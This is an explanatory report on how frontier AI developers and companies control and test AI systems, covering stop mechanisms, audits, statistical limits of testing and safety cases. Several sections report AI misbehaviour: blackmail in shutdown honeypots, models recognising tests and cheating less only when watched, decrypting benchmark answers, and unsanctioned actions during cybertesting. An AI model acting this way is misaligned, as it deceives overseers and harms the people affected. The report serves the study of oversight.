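OpenAI believes it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage. A model in training has not finished the safety training and reviews that a released model has. Researchers may also run it on an unusual scale, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and nobody checks each of the many actions it takes. The company therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, a change Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Isolation limits what a badly behaved model can reach, and monitoring alerts staff if the isolation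 has failed.

Staff then need a way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, rejects the request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because the software stores permissions temporarily.

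Because the refusal happens in the shared software, it does not depend on researchers remembering to write a stop function, which removes one common source of incomplete coverage. Control Room is also built to fail closed, which means that if it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it governs get no output until it is working again. A breakdown is therefore disruptive, but people notice it immediately. If the jobs carried on instead, the company might run without a stop system for weeks and not know. In November the fail-closed rule covered all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

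The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September the whole delay was about 9,000 seconds, so a faster switch would have made little difference if staff spent most of that time deciding. More importantly, OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system pages security staff at the same time, so they can investigate after the job has stopped.

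Moving a model from research to staff use is a large step because employees use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Employees who use OpenAI's coding tool must generally run an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them. OpenAI continues to monitor all use of frontier models, particularly for models sending confidential data where it should not go.

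Before release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. This review provides evidence from real work that a laboratory test could not. After release, the company looks for misuse across groups of accounts, which may reveal patterns that no single conversation would.

The value of these reviews depends on the reviewers' power to refuse approval. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, and its two pauses in 2026 make that more believable. But the November document mainly describes how the controls are designed. The public knows much less about how they operate, and the best evidence comes from incidents OpenAI has chosen to disclose. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements.

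### Controls at companies that use AI

For a bank or hospital that buys its AI rather than training it, the first difficulty is knowing which systems it has. ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns internal auditors that staff often use generative AI tools without permission. An inventory should therefore include those tools as well as official projects. For each system, it might record the supplier, the owner, the approved uses, the decisions the system influences and the date of the last check.

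Companies should approve uses as well as systems, because the same tool can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A language model that drafts a letter for a loan officer to edit needs little scrutiny. If the bank lets it decide who gets the loan, the bank needs to know how often it is wrong and for which applicants. The approval should lapse when the use changes, or a tool approved for drafting may start making decisions without further review.

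Banks have the most developed practice of independent validation, in which qualified people who did not build a model examine it. American regulators set out the practice in 2011 in SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they jointly replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Both are based on effective challenge, which means that the people who challenge a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

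Validation has three parts. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, the validators first examine its conceptual soundness, including whether its assumptions would hold in a recession. They then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3 per cent of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. Finally, they monitor for changes in customers, products or markets that could make the model less accurate. The regulators also advise banks to consider risk across all their models, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

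Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but they may use it before validation is complete if, for instance, the business need is urgent. They should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The revised guidance is less strict than a reader might expect. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They also hold that validation quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, describes the new approach as more explicitly proportional and less prescriptive. This probably saves effort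 on minor models, but it also gives a bank more room to decide that an inconvenient review is unnecessary.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) notes that the 2011 guidance had covered them only implicitly. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults is therefore within the guidance, while a chatbot that explains loans to customers is outside it, and the bank has to work out suitable controls from its general risk procedures. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of these systems. The old validation method is hard to apply to a chatbot because validators can compare a predicted default with whether the borrower repaid, but a chatbot's answer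 often has no such outcome. Banks can still put the chatbot in their inventory and have independent experts challenge it.

A company in any industry can seek certification under the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001. An outside certification body first reviews the company's documents and then examines records and interviews staff to see whether the company follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditors check, among other things, that the company has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, conducts internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and a company can omit some of them if it justifies doing so.

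The certificate applies to the management system, not to any model. The standard sets no pass mark for accuracy or resistance to jailbreaks, and the auditors do not normally attack the product themselves. At the chatbot company, they could confirm that staff test the filter every quarter and act on the results, but they would not decide whether 95 per cent was good enough. The company chooses the scope of the certificate, so a buyer should check whether it includes the product on sale. A company can also use the standard without seeking a certificate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach, but this does not mean that an outside body has checked anything.

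### How controls fail

Many failures begin with a sensible exception. For example, a bank whose old model breaks down in a crisis might start using a new one before validating it, on condition that an analyst reviews the results every week. Six months later, the crisis is over, the analyst has moved to another department, and the bank uses the model routinely, even though nobody decided to use it permanently without validation. The simplest remedy is an expiry date that the software enforces, so that the exception ends unless someone justifies renewing it. Anthropic's cuts to standing access address a similar problem, since people tend to keep permissions long after the work that required them.

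Some exceptions have to continue because outside experts who measure a model's hacking ability need a version with fewer safeguards, or they will measure the safeguards instead. Anthropic now asks these testers to compensate by isolating the test environment, verifying the isolation before each evaluation and monitoring the model while it works. The company is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

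Ownership can also be unclear when outside organisations do the testing. The developer knows the model and the tester runs the environment, and each may assume that the other has checked the connection between model and environment. ICAEW argues that organisations usually struggle with AI risk because ownership and decision rights have not kept pace with adoption, and rarely because the technology is too advanced. That seems right for many companies that buy AI, but it is less convincing for frontier developers, whose models sometimes do things that even a clearly named owner had not foreseen.

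Approval by habit is harder to see, because the control appears to be working. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a month and 20 of them are real. A reviewer who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 98 per cent of the time. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge every one that the automated checks flagged. In April the company froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. Even so, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal.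 A company can also plant a few known faults among the alerts and count how many the reviewers catch.

Finally, people sometimes document a control but do not perform it, so ICAEW advises auditors to test how staff use AI from day to day. The records may show this, for example if a manager's approval is dated after the release or one reviewer completed 40 assessments in two minutes. Auditors should give more weight to records that a control produces as it runs, such as the time a job stopped, than to forms that staff fill in afterwards, since a person can complete a form without doing the check.

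## Technical testing

An auditor can use records to confirm that a monitor paged the right people and that they stopped the job in time, but not to find out how many dangerous actions the monitor missed. To measure that, someone has to give the system inputs of a known kind and record what it does.

### Four kinds of test

Developers and outside evaluators rely on four main kinds of test, each of which supports a different claim.

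| Test | What goes in | What testers measure | What comes out | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Hard tasks, with tools and time | How many tasks the model completes, and how well | Scores, often next to those of human experts | The model can do at least this much |
| Safeguard test | Disguised dangerous requests and ordinary ones | The share of each that the safeguard blocks, and the effort an attack takes | Error rates and a list of successful attacks | The safeguard withstood this much effort from these attackers |
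| Behaviour assessment | Staged situations in which the model could misbehave | How often it does | A rate of misbehaviour, with transcripts | The model behaves this well in situations like these |
| Monitoring after release | Real traffic | Misuse, failures and new kinds of attack | Alerts, incident reports and ideas for new tests | Detectors and users found this much trouble in actual use |

A capability evaluation usually draws on several sources. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. METR also had ten business days of access to the model, which it used to set a few tasks of its own, including an open-ended research project and a contest to train a small language model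 quickly.

METR evaluated the next version, Mythos 5.2, and concluded that it was a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check. METR also thought, with less confidence, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Negative findings about capability are generally weaker than positive ones, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions or another tool.

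Some capability evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the teams' plans probably would not have worked.

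A safeguard test has to include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company had temporarily set a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters flag. With skilled attackers, testers also record how long an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute needed ten hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that figure is more informative to a developer than a percentage would be.

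Behaviour assessments measure what a model tends to do, which may differ greatly from what it can do. A typical scenario is a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. For example, a model working through a company's emails might learn that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Testers run the scenario many times and count how often the model blackmails the engineer. However, testers can only count the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to test for. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

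METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is evidence from monitoring after release, and two specialists disagreed about its value in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit laboratory Transluce, replied that sampling real use does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Chiodo's approach is probably more informative for harms a company can reverse, but testing whether a model helps people make weapons should not wait for real use.

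### What a clean result can show

Suppose the imaginary chatbot company improves its filter until it blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test. The filter's true failure rate may still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a complication that no patient has suffered may still be possible.

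For 3,000 clean trials the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the company receives 10 million similar requests, up to 10,000 failures would be consistent with the test result. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. If a single test request had got through, the bound would have been about 0.16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 requests and sent each one 100 times, they have 3,000 results but may have learned about only 30 requests. If the wording alone determines whether a request gets through, the bound is about 10 per cent. If the grading program misses half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies a failure rate by the number of queries to estimate the harm in use. The estimate changes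 with the definition of failure. The paper compares three definitions, the strictest counting only harmful answers and the broadest including gibberish.

Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. A driver-assistance software architect interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) aims for 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, or one in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure, about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 that made the same general point about small failure probabilities. Engineers who need such low rates also need other evidence, such as analysis of the design.

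The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so it is too optimistic when someone is trying to get past the filter. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets through. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen phrasings has a 97 per cent chance of including none that do. An attacker who finds one after a week of searching can use it every time and post it online for others. For those people the failure rate is close to 100 per cent, even though the company correctly calculated a bound of 0.1 per cent for random requests. Safeguard tests therefore need people who search for failures and build on each partial success. Even then, the result applies only to attackers with similar skill and time.

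Attackers can also wait until testing is over. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) simulated robots that worked together under the direction of a language model. An attacker with access to the model's inputs did nothing until an evaluator had certified the system, and then began to interfere. In 34 of the 36 episodes after certification, the model ordered the robots closer together than a set limit allowed. A stricter test would not have helped, because the attacker did not interfere during testing. In another of Singh's experiments, continued monitoring, with the option to withdraw certification, cut violations from 12 to about 4 in every 24 tasks, though the system also carried out fewer tasks.

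### Models that recognise a test

In Singh's experiments, an outsider changed the system's behaviour after the test. A model might change its own behaviour if it can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured that ability in 12 models. They assembled 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody had a genuine need for the answer. They calculated the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

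Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but models also seem to recognise tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internals review each transcript from its automated behaviour audits. Recognition of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected these numbers and objected that Anthropic had not reported how much the choices changed or in which direction.

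That objection matters because the effect on safety results could be large or negligible. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of honeypots and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the rest. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 10 per cent. Running more honeypots of the same kind would make the testers' estimate more precise, but no closer to the rate in real use.

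Experiments have found effects of different sizes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. When Anthropic had earlier suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

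By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Krywko reports that Transluce, Steinhardt's laboratory, varied who appeared to be asking and found small effects on average, though models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models do not, so testers cannot rely on the reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised someone.

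It is well established that models can recognise tests, but the effect of this recognition probably varies from model to model. Developers should measure the effect for each new model and publish its size next to the safety results. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes the less drastic remedy of limiting an assessment's claims to the conditions under which the testers observed the behaviour.

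Recognizing a test can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Such a score overstates the model's skill at finding information, which the benchmark was meant to measure, although decrypting the answers is a notable capability in itself.

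### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known older case of a product that behaved differently under test. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of them contained software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had exposed the difference in emissions by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

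The case shows that if a product can detect when it is being tested, even repeated passes are poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. It also shows the value of measuring in ordinary use, which for a chatbot means monitoring after release.

But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, and investigators could eventually find the instructions in the code. As far as anyone knows, AI developers have not written anything similar, and they have published much of the evidence that models recognise tests. Models appear to learn to do this during training, and nobody can find the behaviour by reading a model's weights as they could by reading a car's program. A model that recognises a test may also behave no differently, whereas Volkswagen's software detected tests only to change how the car behaved. A car also emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, so a few road trips were enough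 to reveal the problem. A model's worst behaviour might appear once in a million conversations, and a sample of real traffic could easily miss it.

### Training on the test

A developer can also spoil a test by training on cases that resemble it, even if the model never recognises the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail and sabotage in honeypots. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Its average misbehaviour rate across three honeypots fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

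Training on scenarios like the honeypots nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

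Training worked better with a different dataset, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas and was never under temptation itself. This dataset produced the same improvement on the honeypots with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the wider audit. This result is more convincing because the training cases looked so little like the test. The team could tell the two methods apart only because it had kept some tests out of training.

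Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as performance on their current tests and "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". To apply the rule of three to this result, a reader would also need to know how many independent scenarios the tests included.

### Tests that strong models outgrow

Testers call a capability test saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

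The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original data showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, the range spans more than a year of progress. The range was so wide because the task set was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, and testers had often guessed how long those would take a human.

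By June 2026 the problem was worse. METR tried to find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's ability by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. METR judged that the model probably still could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely on other evidence, including past trends and information from Anthropic. When an evaluator's own tests cannot find a model's limits, it depends more on the company it is evaluating.

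METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Tasks like this can still reveal differences between models and people, but the scores depend on human judgement, and each task takes longer to run and grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

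### Elicitation and configuration

A low score may also reflect weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic included weak elicitation among the lapses it reported in 2024. The number of attempts allowed can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem on 20 per cent of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and an attacker who can recognise a correct answer may be willing to try ten times.

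Prompts that suit one model may not suit another. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions understated some models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on their scale, a large error given that the models' scores spanned only 0.13. Safety training can also hide a capability, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

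The variant differed from the product that customers use, and such differences are common. Changing any part of a model's configuration, including its version, instructions, tools and safeguards, can change the result. METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern a snapshot of the model. Anthropic released the model on 9 November.

Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had to decide whether they were scoring the model or the service that Anthropic sold under that name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that prompts flagged by Anthropic's filters never reached the model. In the company's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and in its coding tool only a separate log entry recorded the switch. In the programming interface, which most evaluators used, flagged requests failed unless evaluators had set up another model to take over.

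It is worth testing a model both without safeguards, to show what a thief who stole the weights could do, and as a full service, to show what customers can do. Using the result of one test to support a claim about the other causes problems. Removing safeguards can also make the test dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one such case, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

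### What the other layers get from testing

For internal controls, a test provides evidence that a safeguard works or reveals a specific fault to fix. Its results can also serve as a warning to policy staff that a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic concluded from its tests that Opus 5.5 had crossed the company's threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.

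A warning is useful only if the company has decided in advance what would count as one. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic never says what score would have reached it. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and he doubts the method will catch the important change before it happens.

Companies cannot determine from test results which risks matter or what failure rate is acceptable. Even if testers could measure precisely how well a model manipulates people, developers would still disagree about whether manipulation needs a threshold. Most companies would accept a filter that misses 0.1 per cent of requests for bad diet advice, but perhaps not one that misses the same share of requests about pathogens.

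A measurement does not make anyone responsible for acting on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring promptly triggered an alert, but staff were slow to stop the job.

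## From test result to decision

A test score has no effect until someone applies a rule to it and someone else carries out the resulting decision. Information changes hands at least five times between a written policy and a running product, and some of it can be lost each time.

| Handover | What passes | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to testing | A threshold in words, which testers turn into tasks and a score | The tasks measure something easier than the policy describes |
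| Testing to release review | An estimate, its uncertainty and details of the version tested | A summary keeps the score and drops the rest |
| Release review to controls | A decision and its conditions | A condition has no owner or deadline |
| Controls to incident reports | Alerts, logs and complaints | Staff dismiss an alert, or nobody monitors the channel |
| Incident reports to all three layers | A cause and proposed changes | Engineers fix the fault, but nobody changes the test or the policy |

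The imaginary chatbot company set its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantially more help than a search engine would. Testers cannot measure "substantially", so they wrote 225 laboratory problems that novices fail to solve with a search engine, and the company set the threshold at 20 per cent solved. Nobody has shown that help becomes substantial at 20 per cent rather than 10, so the company should at least record why it chose 20 per cent.

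Anthropic had a similar difficulty in 2025, when its policy required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company could not set a precise numerical target because there were no solid real-world statistics on the risk that AI would help people make weapons. Anthropic took the policy to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly, for instance as covering unlikely routes too. Anthropic published its interpretation with its evidence, so readers can disagree with either.

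The later handovers fail in more ordinary ways. A release meeting might approve the chatbot on condition that engineers first connect the overnight service to the filter. If that condition is recorded only in the minutes, the release software will ship the product even if the engineers haven't made the connection. After release, staff need a way to report what goes wrong. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for this in September. Such a process is most useful when the reports also reach the people who write the tests and the policy.

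### A score of 17 per cent

Suppose the company's new model solves 38 of the 225 problems, or 17 per cent. If the problems are independent, the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 225), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 12 to 22 per cent.

If the decision rule uses the central estimate, the company compares 17 with 20 and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. If the rule requires stricter safeguards unless the company can rule out that the threshold has been reached, the company compares 22 with 20 and has to add them. A slide reading "17 per cent, below threshold" is enough to apply the first rule, but it omits the 22 per cent needed to apply the second.

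Each rule leads to a different kind of mistake. A model whose true rate is exactly 20 per cent would go without the stricter safeguards nearly half the time under the first rule, and only about 4 per cent of the time under the second. But the second rule would impose them about three times in four on a model whose true rate is 17 per cent, which does not need them.

The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the reviewers know nothing else about the model, they might put the chance that its true rate exceeds 20 per cent at about one in nine. The odds are then eight to one that the model is below the threshold, so the stricter safeguards are worth having if leaving them off a dangerous model would do more than eight times as much harm as putting them on a safe one. That is surely the case when the risk involves biological weapons, but it may not be for a chatbot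 that recommends recipes.

The second rule also gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly, whereas under the first, a small and noisy test never counts against a release. With the same score on about 600 problems, the margin of error would shrink to three points and the company could just about rule out the threshold.

A policy that uses the second rule must specify the confidence level in advance. At 70 per cent confidence, the interval in the example runs from 14.4 to 19.6 per cent, which excludes the threshold. A company that set the confidence level after seeing the score could therefore pick a level that produced the decision it wanted.

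Even a well-chosen interval accounts only for chance variation in which problems the testers wrote and how the model answered them, not for weak elicitation. If better prompts had helped the model solve ten more problems, it would have scored 21 per cent. The reviewers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's best performance, and they may want a margin on top of the interval.

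### Two decisions without a clear measurement

Anthropic used a version of the second rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy then grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. A model needed level 3 if it had crossed the threshold for known weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below that threshold. The threshold then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need level 3. It could not yet conclude this about Opus 4, so it applied the level 3 protections while it continued testing. It did rule out the need for level 4.

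The new protections included real-time filters for a narrow class of weapons-related information and more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are a very large file, so stealing them would take a long time and security staff would be more likely to notice.

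Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing these measures because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold. The preparation probably made the decision much easier. Without it, the company would have had to delay the launch or persuade itself that the model was safely below the threshold.

Anthropic's account leaves some doubt about whether it had to apply level 3 protections to Opus 4. It called the step proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, but the same policy required level 3 for any model whose status it had not determined. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence.

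Both companies could act on doubt fairly easily because they could still release their models. The rule would be much harder to follow if crossing a threshold meant halting development.

The November 2026 decision concerned Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. It revised the threshold in July, and on 10 November it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

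The policy's threshold covers a doubling of the pace of progress that the company either observes or expects. Including expectations makes sense because protections take months to build, and a company that waited until it had measured a doubling might start too late.

A forecast is harder to check than a test score. Outsiders with access to Opus 4 could run their own weapons tests and dispute Anthropic's results, but they mostly have to wait to check a forecast about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic could make its forecast easier to check by publishing the pace it expects and by what date. A less careful company with the same discretion could forecast no acceleration and carry on as before.

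It is also unclear what the declaration commits Anthropic to. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, one of which is when it has a clear lead with a model that crosses this threshold. Because the declaration is based on future models, Anthropic could argue that no existing model has triggered the promise.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Decisions like these combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case shows how that evidence fits together, which a list of test results does not. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument.

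A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the filter reads every customer request". The evidence might be two matching counts of a million a day, one from the billing system and one from the filter's log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, every answer creates a billing entry and every filtered request creates a log entry, so a request that bypassed the filter would make the billing count higher. Spelling out the argument also exposes its weak point. If the filter logged some requests twice, the counts could match even though others had bypassed it.

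Suppose the chatbot company decides that it cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold, and adds the stricter safeguards. The main claim of its safety case is that releasing the model to customers for the next six months adds very little to the risk that a novice will make a biological weapon. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Layer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. The policy covers the routes a novice would most likely take | Policy | The company's biologist listed the routes, and two outside experts checked the list |
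| B. The filter is hard to get past on those routes | Technical testing | It blocked all 3,000 test requests, and ten skilled attackers found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours each |
| C. Every customer request goes through the filter | Internal controls | The billing and filter counts match in every channel |
| D. The company finds and fixes any jailbreak within ten days | Internal controls | In three unannounced drills, staff fixed planted jailbreaks in four, six and nine days |

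The argument is that a novice would need several weeks of help, and that nobody will get help for that long if the company has identified the right routes, guards them well in every channel and closes any gap within ten days.

Without the billing count, claim C is unsupported, because the filter's log is not enough on its own. Claims A, B and D still stand, but the main claim also loses its support, because an attacker could use an unfiltered channel. Testing the filter with more attacks would not fix this. The company has to recover the count or make a narrower claim, for instance by releasing the model only on the website and the phone app, where it can show that the counts match.

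Removing the outside experts' check weakens both claim A and claim B. Claim A then rests on one biologist, and claim B rests on requests that the testers wrote from the same list of routes. Drawing up the case reveals this possible common-cause failure before an incident occurs.

Real safety cases have the same structure but are much longer. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report argues that the protections for Opus 4 met the company's own standard. According to the report, a novice would have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a jailbreak that worked on most of them and still produced detailed answers. Part of the evidence came from a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four answered all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average.

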